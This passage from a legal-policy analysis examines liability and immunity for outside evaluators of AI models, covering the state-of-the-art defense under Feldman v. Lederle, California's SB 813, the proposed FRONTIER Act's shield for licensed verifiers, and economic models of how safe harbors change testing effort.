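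Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its ruling in *Beshada*. Carol Feldman blamed her gray teeth on Declomycin, an antibiotic that her father, a doctor, gave her between 1960 and 1963. The manufacturer, Lederle, said nobody had known of this side effect when it issued its literature for doctors. The court accepted that such ignorance could be a defense, observing that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing", and limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances.

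Under *Feldman*, a manufacturer must warn of a danger if it should have known of it from information reasonably available or obtainable. The court holds the manufacturer to an expert's knowledge of its field. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients would be enough, even without scientific evidence. Lederle, the manufacturer in the case, could not show that it lacked this knowledge in 1963, because in November 1962 it had written to the FDA proposing a warning about stained teeth. The court ordered a new trial.

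*Feldman* is more lenient than the European rule because it holds manufacturers only to what a well-informed manufacturer would have learned. The European judges presumed that a producer knows the most advanced accessible research in any field.

### What the defense would mean for an evaluator

These rules cover products, so they apply to evaluators only by analogy. The European Union's new directive lists the businesses that can be liable for a defective product. The list includes manufacturers, importers and distributors, but not testers. The directive leaves other national liability rules in place, so patients in the hospital case might sue the developer under the directive and the evaluator for negligence. The developer could not reduce what it owed the patients by blaming the evaluator.

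The court in *Feldman* similarly contrasted drug manufacturers with doctors and dentists, who provide professional judgment and are liable only if they are careless. Courts would probably treat evaluators like the doctors and dentists. In a negligence case, the state of the art is normally part of the argument about what reasonable care required. Lawmakers could make it a separate defense for evaluators, but product law would resolve only some of the questions this would raise.

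The defense depends partly on the date at which the state of the art is judged. For a manufacturer, this is usually the day the product goes on sale, and the closest equivalent for an evaluator is the day it delivers its report. Suppose an evaluator finishes testing on January 20 and reports on February 1, and the developer releases the model on April 1. If a better technique appears on January 25, a court might expect the evaluator to try it or at least mention it. If the technique appears on March 1, the developer should consider it, but the evaluator has finished its work. A contract for continuous monitoring would extend the evaluator's responsibility, much as control over updates extends a developer's. Reissuing an old report would also extend it. In *Feldman*, the trial judge considered only what Lederle knew in 1960, and the higher court called this an error because the company kept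 selling the drug.

A laboratory's unpublished elicitation methods would not normally count as accessible, because outsiders cannot see its internal files, whereas the Manchurian study was in print. The exception is when the laboratory is the evaluator's client. If the evaluator could have learned the method by asking, the information was "obtainable" in the *Feldman* sense, and an evaluator that never asked would have little excuse. If it asked and the laboratory refused, it should record the refusal in its report. The laboratory itself could hardly claim that the ability was undiscoverable when its own staff had the means to find it.

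Cost is a weak excuse under the European test, because the standard is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the search was not worth the money. Cost matters more under a feasibility test or in a negligence case. Limited access to the model is a harder problem. An evaluator that can only send prompts through the developer's website cannot retrain the model. If the standard is what anyone could have found, the evaluator loses, because the developer had full access and could have found the ability. But if limited access is always an excuse, an evaluator can accept a cheap contract for two days of prompting and later plead that nothing better was possible. The court in *Beshada* had a similar worry about companies benefiting from their own neglect. A fairer rule would judge evaluators by the best method possible with the access they had, provided that they disclosed the limits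 in their reports and claimed nothing beyond them.

The burden of proof may decide many cases, since there is often little evidence about what was knowable on a past date. The European directives and *Feldman* place the burden on the manufacturer, while in negligence the injured person normally has to prove carelessness. An evaluator with the burden would have to prove that no method accessible at the time would have found the ability. It might do this by running those methods on a saved copy of the model, if the developer had kept one and would cooperate. Parties dispute this burden even when the technology is simple. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Cavanaugh v. Skil Corp*, a man lost a toe when a portable circular saw ran across the floor. The manufacturer appealed a $160,000 verdict, arguing in part that the judge had wrongly made it prove the state of the art.

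Later discoveries could create a duty to revise a report. Under *Feldman*, a manufacturer that learns of a danger after selling a product may have to take reasonable steps to notify buyers. By analogy, an evaluator that discovers in July that a new technique overturns its January result should promptly tell the developer, and perhaps anyone else it knows is relying on the report. The evaluator cannot recall or repair the model, so a warning is about all the duty could require. The manufacturer's duty also covers dangers that it *should* have learned about. Evaluators under the same duty would have to follow new research relevant to every model they had ever tested, which a small organization could not afford. An expiry date on each report would limit this duty.

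### The two defenses compared

In the examples below, a protocol requires ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, and the best accessible method is a published form of further training. Each evaluator misses an ability the model has. The law treats both compliance and the state-of-the-art argument as complete defenses, whereas most American courts do not treat compliance as a complete defense.

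| | Used the best accessible method | Used a weaker method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol | The evaluator makes all 400 attempts, then trains the model further. Only a technique invented later exposes the ability. Compliance defense: succeeds. State-of-the-art defense: succeeds. | The evaluator makes all 400 attempts and stops. The published training would have exposed the ability for $20,000. Compliance defense: succeeds. State-of-the-art defense: fails. |
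| Departed from the protocol | The evaluator drops half the tasks as outdated and spends the time on further training and harder tasks. Only a technique invented later exposes the ability. Compliance defense: fails. State-of-the-art defense: succeeds. | The evaluator tries 15 tasks once each. The published training would have exposed the ability. Compliance defense: fails. State-of-the-art defense: fails. |

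The compliance defense protects the evaluator that stopped after 400 attempts, even if its staff had read about the training and expected it to work. It does not protect the evaluator that replaced outdated tasks with better ones, which could still argue in an ordinary negligence case that it had taken reasonable care.

The state-of-the-art defense can also protect careless work. In its European form, it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the defendant did. If no technique then known could have exposed the ability, even the evaluator that tried 15 tasks once each would escape liability by luck. This is reasonable as a rule about compensation, because a careful test would have missed the ability too.

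### The cost of a moving standard

A major advantage of the state-of-the-art defense is that its requirements change as knowledge advances, without anyone having to rewrite a protocol. Once a better method becomes accessible, an evaluator that ignores it loses the defense if the method would have found the ability. But nobody can say in advance exactly when a method will become accessible, or when the evidence for it will be strong enough to act on.

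In *Feldman*, the two sides' experts read the same literature but disagreed by years about when Lederle should have started investigating. The plaintiff's expert said it should have started by 1956, when a study found that tetracycline, the drug family that includes Declomycin, accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice. The company's expert replied that before 1962 the reports of stained teeth concerned only cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses. In AI evaluation, experts might similarly disagree about whether a preprint from early January, with results on two small models, should have changed a test that finished three weeks later.

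Disputes like this are expensive. The English hepatitis trial included about ten days of oral argument on the law alone. According to CMS, the judgment ran to about 170 pages and the claimants' costs were reported to be around £3 million. In an evaluator's case, the court would have to hear rival experts on whether the evaluator should have used a better method, because its logs would not settle that question. The evaluator might not learn whether it had a defense until the end of the trial.

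## What current AI laws and bills offer evaluators

Most AI laws and bills that deal with outside testing protect the developer that pays for it and leave the evaluator subject to ordinary negligence law. The main exception is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026. It would bar almost every lawsuit against a licensed evaluator after a catastrophe, even if the evaluator had tested carelessly.

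Several of these measures use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for an outside body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI risks. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, traces the idea to work Fathom's staff did a decade ago.

### California's SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered less protection with each major rewrite. In 2025 it gave an affirmative defense to developers whose models had a certificate from a state-approved private body. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A June 2026 draft had neither protection (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). In July McNerney agreed to add a much weaker clause about audits, which stayed in the law the governor signed on September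 9.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which includes a clause on lawsuits alleging that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system caused harm. In these lawsuits, the fact that someone has audited to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause puts the ordinary American rule on compliance into statutory form.

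In the hospital case, the clause would matter if the hospital sued the developer. The developer could tell the jury about the audit, and the hospital could respond by pointing out what the audit had missed. The clause makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whatever its result. A developer could therefore mention an audit that went badly, though the hospital would then bring up the findings.

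If the hospital sued the evaluator instead, the clause would probably not apply, because the complaint would be about careless testing, and the evaluator's own use of the model in January harmed nobody. The clause and its two earlier drafts all protect whoever is sued over the AI system itself, usually the developer, and none gives evaluators immunity.

Under another provision, which could help evaluators slightly, failing to comply with one of the law's standards does not by itself create liability. An evaluator that replaced outdated tasks with better ones would not be liable for that alone, although a court could still treat the departure from the standard as evidence of carelessness.

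The audit clause will have little effect until California identifies standards. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop its criteria for IVOs. In doing so, it must "identify and consider" existing standards from governments, professional bodies, auditors and AI companies. The law does not make clear whether every standard the agency considers counts as identified. If so, a developer could be audited against an undemanding standard and still present the audit in court.

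It is also unclear whether a dangerous capability evaluation counts as an audit. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, but the liability clause refers only to "an audit", which could include other kinds of testing.

SB 813 does not require anyone in California to hire an IVO, so one of the law's few incentives to pay for an audit is its value as evidence. IVOs must report on their methods every year and cannot accept fees that depend on the results of their assessments. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO after considering factors such as departures from appropriate standards, poor records, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses.

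A companion bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, passed the Assembly in 2025. That version would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and give each client a written report, and it would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. It would not protect auditors from lawsuits in return. On July 1, 2026, AB 1405 was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee. At that point, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the signed version of SB 813 has no such condition.

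### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. *A View from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the draft already included a liability shield for IVOs. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the head of CAISI, the federal center for AI standards, would have licensed the IVOs, and large frontier developers would have had to hire them.

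The July bill, H.R. 9925, would move licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

By early December Trahan had put forward a revised version, which Obernolte had not formally joined. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills and reports that the revision still relies on IVOs and would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have overridden many of them. The comparison does not mention evaluator immunity, so the July text is the latest version known to contain it.

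Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes an IVO immune "from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for all claims for loss connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The only condition is that the IVO held a license at the time of the assessment.

A catastrophic risk, in the bill's terms, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

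- The model gives help with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

If the attack in the hospital case seriously injured 30 patients and did $40 million of damage, it would fall well below both thresholds, and the patients could probably sue the evaluator for ordinary negligence. If it seriously injured 60 patients, the immunity would probably apply. The evaluator could argue that the immunity also covers the smaller attack because the danger was catastrophic even though few people happened to be hurt, but on the natural reading, evaluators are safer from lawsuits when the harm is worse.

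This has some logic, because a testing company can buy insurance against a claim for a few million dollars but probably not against one for several billion. Still, it is awkward that the same careless test would lead to a lawsuit or to immunity depending on how many patients were in the building.

Because the immunity covers "all claims for loss", it seems to bar suits by the developer and its investors as well as by victims. But it would not cover a false alarm. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model. If the IVO is wrong, no catastrophe has materialized, so nothing in section 5(q) would stop the developer from suing over lost revenue. An evaluator worried only about lawsuits would therefore have more reason to stay silent than to raise the alarm.

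### The exception for willful misconduct

The immunity has one exception. People who suffer serious physical injury, or the representatives of people who die, can sue if the IVO's willful misconduct caused the injury or death. This federal claim is the only one they can bring, and they can bring it only in a federal district court, which would mostly apply the substantive law of the state where the misconduct occurred.

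The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from section 247d-6d(c)(1) of title 42 of the US Code. That section is part of the PREP Act, a 2005 law that shields those who make and distribute vaccines and other products for health emergencies. Under the definition, the defendant must have acted or failed to act in a way that meets three conditions:

- The purpose was wrongful, and the defendant intended to achieve it.
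- The defendant knew that there was no legal or factual justification.
- The defendant disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

All three must be true. Under the PREP Act, this standard is harder to meet than any form of negligence or recklessness, so a merely reckless evaluator would be immune.

For example, suppose the hospital attack injures 60 patients and any of three evaluators could have done the January test. The first had never heard of the extra training that would have exposed the ability. The second had read about it and expected it to work, but skipped it to save $20,000. The third took a bribe to report that the model was safe. The first is immune, and the second probably is too, because wanting to save money is not obviously a wrongful purpose, however bad the decision. Only the third is likely to face a trial.

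Even then, the hospital could recover nothing for its wrecked computers, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury. If a model caused $3 billion of damage to a power grid and nobody was seriously hurt, no one could sue the IVO, even over a faked report.

The patients would also have to prove both the misconduct and its connection to their injuries by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases. They could not demand any documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask for dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request.

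That last rule may matter most in practice. Evidence of a bribe or a faked test would be in the evaluator's messages and logs, but patients would have to describe deliberate wrongdoing in enough detail to survive a motion to dismiss before they could see those records. They could use the public version of the assessment report, but it may omit trade secrets, security details and the developer's methods of preventing risk. The bill also exempts assessment reports held by the government from freedom of information requests. The fraud exception to Michigan's drug immunity had a similar problem.

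The bill also includes a compliance defense. As a matter of law, an IVO has not committed willful misconduct if it acted consistently with its obligations under section 5 and with all applicable "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" from the Under Secretary. This defense would not help the evaluator that took the bribe, because section 5 forbids knowing misrepresentations. But an honest IVO that followed official advice could not be found to have committed willful misconduct, even if its staff knew the advice was out of date.

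An IVO that ignored a recommendation would lose this automatic protection, but the patients would still have to prove all three parts of the definition. The Under Secretary must give public notice and take comments before issuing a regulation, but the bill doesn't require this for guidelines and recommendations, which could have almost the same effect in court.

Much of this closely follows the PREP Act, including the single exception, the high burden of proof and the defense for those who follow official recommendations. But Congress limited the PREP Act's immunity to declared emergencies and paired it with a fund for people seriously injured by the protected products. The July bill puts no time limit on the immunity and has no such fund, so victims of a catastrophe would have to rely on suing the developer.

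### What a license requires

An IVO's immunity depends on its license, so officials would examine the quality of its testing during licensing. An applicant must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and procedure for prescribing fixes. The Under Secretary can license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must also write minimum requirements for assessments.

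Once an IVO has its license, its immunity does not depend on whether it carries out the plan. Suppose an IVO promises 40 hacking tasks with further training, then runs only 15, with no further training. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the lapse materially impairs the IVO's ability to do its job. But the IVO would apparently keep its immunity for that assessment, because it held a license at the time.

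The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models that the IVO verified fail to reach an acceptable level of safety, which the bill defines as anticipated benefits that outweigh the catastrophic risk. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. The bill makes no exception for an IVO that tested carefully and missed an ability nobody could have found.

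A careful IVO and a reckless one that missed the same ability could therefore both lose their licenses, and neither would owe damages. The Under Secretary would have some discretion to treat them differently when judging whether a model's benefits outweighed its risks, and the licensing regulations could add more. As written, though, the bill's license system punishes bad outcomes, and its immunity removes the lawsuit in which a court would decide whether the IVO had been careless.

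Fines would not fill the gap, because the bill sets none for IVOs. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day a developer breaks the verification rules. An IVO that lied to the government could still be prosecuted, since making false statements to federal officials is already a crime.

### Evaluators without immunity

Many evaluators would not be immune under section 5(q). Under section 4(c), developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a third party each year to check whether they followed their own published safety frameworks. These auditors need relevant expertise but not a license, and those without a license would not be immune. An academic team that tests a model on its own initiative would not be immune either, nor would an unlicensed company that a developer hires to run extra tests before release.

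It is less clear whether subcontractors are immune. An IVO can delegate parts of an assessment to a specialist. For example, an IVO without hacking expertise might hire a company such as Irregular to test a model's hacking ability. The specialist would "stand in the place of" the IVO and inherit its obligations, but section 5(q), which grants the immunity, mentions only IVOs. A court might decide that the subcontractor inherits the immunity too. If not, injured patients could sue the specialist that ran the tests, while the IVO that chose it and signed the report stayed immune.

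### Other laws and bills

The other main proposals reward developers, or the companies that use their systems, if they offer any protection at all.

| Measure | Who gets protection | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed in September 2026 | The defendant in a suit about an AI system, usually the developer | An audit to an identified standard, which counts as evidence |
| FRONTIER Act, as of July 2026 | Licensed IVOs | Holding a license at the time of the assessment |
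| Ohio HB 628, a bill | Apparently developers and deployers | Verification by an IVO |
| Illinois SB 315, passed in May 2026 | Nobody | No protection on offer |
| RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill | Developers of AI that professionals use in their work | Publishing technical information about the model |
| EU AI Act, in force | Companies that must comply with the Act | Following an official European standard |

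Ohio's bill appears to follow the earlier California drafts, in which verification would have helped the company that hired the verifier.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires developers of large AI models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the AI field has few of either. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the bill in July, it mentioned no liability protection for auditors. Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign the bill, and later that month the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office listed it among state statutes.

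Illinois would thus require companies to hire auditors but give those auditors no special defense if they are sued. Plaintiffs could even cite the reference to accepted standards against an auditor, as the legislature's view of what a competent auditor does.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act concerns AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use when serving clients. It would give developers immunity from suits over a model's errors if they published enough about how the model works and where it fails, unless they had been reckless or dishonest. The bill does not mention evaluators. If it protected the developer of a hospital's diagnostic tool, an injured patient might instead sue the evaluator that had tested the tool.

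The EU's AI Act has a "presumption of conformity". If a company follows a harmonized standard, one that a European standards body wrote at the Commission's request, regulators must presume that its product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption helps the company sell its product and satisfy the authorities, but it does not prevent an injured person from seeking compensation.

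The EU AI Act treats evaluators differently than the FRONTIER Act does. For some high-risk AI systems, companies need an assessment by a notified body, which is what TÜV Rheinland was in the breast implant cases. A notified body that meets the relevant standards is presumed fit for the job. But the Act requires it to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on its liability or does the assessment itself. European lawmakers assumed that a tester may have to pay for its mistakes and tried to make sure that it can. However, these bodies do not assess the general-purpose models that the FRONTIER Act covers, so their insurers do not face catastrophes on the same scale.

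### The political arguments

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have said a good deal about independent verification but very little about immunity. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's summary of section 5 covers licensing, access to developers' records, emergency referrals and fines for developers, but omits the immunity clause. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), on the June draft, presented the plan as a way to turn the leading state rules on transparency and audits into national standards.

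Fathom supports the bill as a way to build a competitive market of independent verifiers. Immunity would help build one, since new entrants have the least money to defend themselves. The July bill also provides for an annual government report on the number of licensed IVOs and the barriers to entry, which suggests that its sponsors were worried about a shortage.

King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Such standards would soon fall behind the technology, which is a good reason for licensing but is not a reason for the immunity. California has adopted a system of designated IVOs without immunity, and Congress could do the same.

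In a letter opposing AB 1405, by contrast, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations said that AI auditors need a framework that makes them face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. Developers have an interest in this, because a company that relied on a bad audit would want the auditor to share the blame and the cost. But the complaint is also fair, because the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire IVOs and leave those developers with no claim against a negligent IVO after a catastrophe.

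The same letter described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards and too few resources. Supporters of immunity can argue that auditors therefore need encouragement. Critics can reply that immunity is premature because nobody can yet tell which auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues' warning about broad protections for shallow audits concerned developers, but it applies at least as well to evaluators.

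Their other worry, that victims might have nobody to sue, is less of a problem here. The July bill gives developers no similar immunity and preserves state laws of general application, which should include the ordinary law of negligence. Victims would also lose little money by being unable to sue the IVO, since an evaluator with $5 million in assets could pay only 0.5% of a $1 billion loss. They would lose more by missing the chance to obtain the evaluator's records and have a court decide whether it had been careless.

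Business groups also objected to the design of SB 813. TechNet complained of a growing patchwork of state rules, citing Ohio's bill and a pilot program in Connecticut. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission in an earlier draft could know enough to set standards for every industry. The final law dropped the commission and relies more on existing standards. This addresses the Chamber's objection but makes the quality of those standards more important.

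Demand for evaluators is growing faster than these protections. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California does not have to finish its IVO criteria until a year later, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The first auditors will have to rely on their contracts, insurance and ordinary negligence law.

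## How a safe harbor changes an evaluator's effort

A safe harbor can make an evaluator's testing more thorough, less thorough or no different. The effect depends mainly on how much the evaluator would otherwise expect to pay for missing a dangerous ability.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability 10%. An evaluator can choose among three levels of testing:

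- Basic testing costs $50,000 and misses the ability 40% of the time when it is present.
- Protocol testing follows a published protocol, costs $100,000 and misses the ability 20% of the time.
- Extended testing goes beyond the protocol, costs $200,000 and misses the ability 5% of the time.

Let X be the expected payout after a miss, which is the chance that someone traces the miss to the evaluator multiplied by the sum the evaluator then pays. A 10% chance of paying $20 million, for example, makes X $2 million. The evaluator chooses the level of testing with the lowest total cost:

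total cost = testing cost + (10% × miss rate × X)

This comes to $50,000 + 0.04X for basic testing, $100,000 + 0.02X for protocol testing and $200,000 + 0.005X for extended testing. Without a safe harbor, basic testing is cheapest when X is below $2.5 million, protocol testing is cheapest between $2.5 million and about $6.67 million, and extended testing is cheapest above that.

The safe harbor removes the payout for protocol testing, so protocol testing always costs $100,000 in total. Basic testing is now cheapest only if X is below $1.25 million, because only then is $50,000 + 0.04X less than $100,000. Extended testing is never cheapest, even if the safe harbor also protects evaluators who complete the protocol and then go further, because the work alone costs $200,000.

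There are therefore four ranges. The table checks one value of X in each.

| X | Basic | Protocol | Extended | Protocol with safe harbor | Effect of the safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (below $1.25 million) | $90,000 | $120,000 | $205,000 | $100,000 | None: the evaluator stays at basic |
| $2 million ($1.25 million to $2.5 million) | $130,000 | $140,000 | $210,000 | $100,000 | Effort rises from basic to protocol |
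| $5 million ($2.5 million to $6.67 million) | $250,000 | $200,000 | $225,000 | $100,000 | Effort stays at protocol and the bill halves |
| $10 million (above $6.67 million) | $450,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | Effort falls from extended to protocol |

Over 1,000 evaluations, basic testing would miss 40 dangerous abilities, protocol testing would miss 20, and extended testing would miss 5. The safe harbor therefore prevents 20 misses when X is $2 million and adds 15 when X is $10 million. When X is $5 million, it doesn't change the number of misses, but the evaluator keeps an average of $100,000 per evaluation that would otherwise go to injured people.

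Immunity that does not depend on the testing, like that in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would remove X from all three formulas if catastrophes were the evaluator's only legal risk. Basic testing would then always be cheapest, and only the licensing rules would give the evaluator a reason to do more.

### Why the expected payout is probably small

In the example, a safe harbor has an effect only if X is at least $1.25 million. X is probably far lower for most of today's evaluators, because there is usually no independent record showing that a test missed something.

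The same problem weakens liability for pollution and other health risks. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of a person with lung cancer, who may not know whether it came from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Some harms also appear only after many years, or are so small for each victim that none finds it worthwhile to sue. Victims of a capability that an evaluator missed would have to trace their injury to a particular model and then to a particular test.

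Suppose that one missed capability in twenty leads to visible harm, as in the earlier example about track records, and that victims can trace one in five of those harms to the evaluator. The chance of a payout after a miss is then 1%, so X would reach $1.25 million only if the payout were $125 million. An evaluator with $5 million in assets and no insurance cannot pay that much, so its X is at most $50,000. Its expected payout with basic testing is then only $2,000 per evaluation. The safe harbor would offer the evaluator $2,000 of legal protection in return for $50,000 of extra testing.

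The evaluator's assets also limit how much damage a safe harbor can do. Even if victims traced every miss, X could not exceed $5 million for an uninsured evaluator with $5 million, so liability would never have led it to choose extended testing. A safe harbor is mostly likely to reduce effort among rich or heavily insured evaluators. For a large accounting firm with $1 billion at stake and the same 1% chance of paying it, X would be $10 million.

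The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in suggest that harm may become easier to trace, but victims would still need to connect it to an outside test as well as to the developer's model.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the evaluator pays for every miss that someone traces to it. Under negligence law, the evaluator pays only if it was careless. If courts clearly required extended testing, an evaluator that did it would owe nothing, and extended testing would become the cheapest choice at $5 million instead of $6.67 million. If courts clearly required only protocol testing, the evaluator would already have the protection a safe harbor offers. A safe harbor therefore reduces effort only if courts would or might have demanded more than the protocol.

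The example also ignores reputation. A safe harbor does not stop clients from leaving after a miss becomes public. If the evaluator expected each miss to cost it more than $6.67 million in future business, it would choose extended testing even with a safe harbor, as long as the safe harbor covered the extra work. A miss can also hurt the evaluator's reputation without causing any injury or lawsuit, for instance when a second team finds the problem. But the client is often the developer, which may not mind an evaluator that rarely finds problems.

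Finally, the evaluator in the example cares only about average costs. A lawsuit could close down a small nonprofit, so the nonprofit might fear one far more than the average cost suggests. It would then behave as if X were larger, which could bring it into the range where a safe harbor improves testing.

### Combining liability with a required standard

The evaluator's choice is a simple case of the one that Shavell modeled. In his version, a party that might cause an accident picks a level of spending on care, x, to minimize

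x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending x rises, q is the chance of a lawsuit, h is the harm and y is the party's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because the party can't pay more than it has. Society would prefer the party to minimize x + p(x)h, which counts all the harm. Liability produces too little care whenever q is below 1 or the assets are smaller than the harm.

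Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator does not know how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard for everyone, based on the average risk. Parties that pose less risk than average then spend too much, and those that pose more spend too little.

Using regulation and liability together is often best. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, the best standard under regulation alone requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit after an accident, the regulator can lower the standard to $70, because the threat of liability leads most of them to spend more than that. If they have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

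A safe harbor removes liability for anyone who meets the standard. On Shavell's reasoning, this does little harm if liability was too weak to make anyone exceed the standard. But Shavell assumes a compulsory standard, and a safe harbor is optional. When X is $1 million, the evaluator in the example ignores the safe harbor and does basic testing, while a law requiring protocol testing would halve its misses. If most evaluators have a small X, lawmakers who want better testing have more reason to require a protocol than to offer a safe harbor for following one.

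Shavell's point about unequal risks also applies, because evaluators may know that some models are more dangerous than others. Suppose early results suggest a 30% chance that a model has the ability, and X is $5 million. Without a safe harbor, extended testing now has the lowest total cost, at $275,000, compared with $400,000 for protocol testing. With the safe harbor, protocol testing costs the evaluator only $100,000, so it does that instead. The same safe harbor at the same X left effort unchanged for the ordinary model, which had a 10% chance, so the safe harbor has its worst effects on the models that most need further testing.

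In a less technical article the next year, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it is likely to be sued, and what the system costs to run. Evaluators' knowledge of their tests favors liability, since they can see when a protocol suits a model badly. Running costs also favor liability, because courts act only after harm occurs. Evaluators' small assets and their chance of escaping a lawsuit favor regulation, and for catastrophic risks these two factors seem likely to outweigh the others.

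### When nobody knows what a court will require

With a safe harbor, evaluators also know in advance how much testing is enough. This can be useful even if it does not reduce the average payout, because uncertainty about the legal standard can lead them to test too much or too little. The usual reference for this result is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper, sets out the mathematics.

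In the working paper, x is the amount of risk that a defendant takes, and x* is the best amount for society. L(x) is the expected harm at that level of risk, and F(x) is the chance that a court will find it unlawful. The defendant's incentive at the best level is

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of losing rise with risk. If the result is positive, the defendant gains by taking more risk than is best. If it is negative, the defendant gains by taking less. The first part reflects the chance of escaping liability altogether, which makes carelessness cheaper. The second reflects the value of improving the odds in court. If a little more care greatly improves the chance of avoiding the whole bill, a defendant may take more care than the risk justifies.

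Suppose that X is $6 million for the evaluator and that the full expected harm from a miss is also $6 million. Protocol testing is then best for society. The table shows what happens if courts are lenient and barely distinguish between levels of testing, and if they are strict about anything short of extended testing.

| Chance that the court finds carelessness (basic, protocol, extended) | Basic | Protocol | Extended | Evaluator's choice |
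|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator pays for every miss | $290,000 | $220,000 | $230,000 | Protocol |
| 30%, 25%, 10% | $122,000 | $130,000 | $203,000 | Basic, too little |
| 100%, 90%, 10% | $290,000 | $208,000 | $203,000 | Extended, too much |

A safe harbor corrects both mistakes by reducing the cost of protocol testing to $100,000, but only because the protocol happens to require the right amount of testing. If extended testing were best for society, the same safe harbor would lock in too little testing.

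Evaluators are probably less likely to test too much than too little. Calfee and Craswell found that the pressure toward excessive care disappears if defendants pay only for the extra harm their violation caused. Negligence law works similarly when liability depends on whether a better test would have found the ability. An evaluator that tests slightly too little would then owe slightly more, instead of suddenly owing for every ability it misses, and the remaining incentive is to take too little care.

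Judges' hindsight bias could still lead evaluators to do more work. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou model judges who, after a scandal, credit an auditor with less work than its files show. If the bias is mild, auditors do excessive work to satisfy the judge. If it is strong, they stop trying to do so and choose the amount of work that minimizes their own costs and damages, which in this model is also the best amount for society.

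Some obvious remedies do not reliably work. A cap on damages leaves excessive auditing in place if it is too high and leads to too little auditing if it is too low. Holding auditors liable only for gross negligence works if the leniency exactly cancels the bias. A protocol with steps that anyone can count may work better, because it makes it harder for a judge to underestimate the work.

### How precise the protocol should be

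Evaluators would face both a vague legal duty and a written standard, as financial auditors already do. *Auditors' Liability, Vague Due Care, and Auditing Standards* (Schwartz, 1998) is one of several studies of that combination.

The precision of a standard can change how hard auditors work. Willekens and Simunic (2007), in *Precision in auditing standards*, model auditors who share liability with a company's directors. In their model, making a precise standard slightly vaguer leads auditors to work harder. Beyond a certain point, more vagueness reduces effort because auditors start to risk breaking the standard, and if the standard is vaguer still, they make no effort at all.

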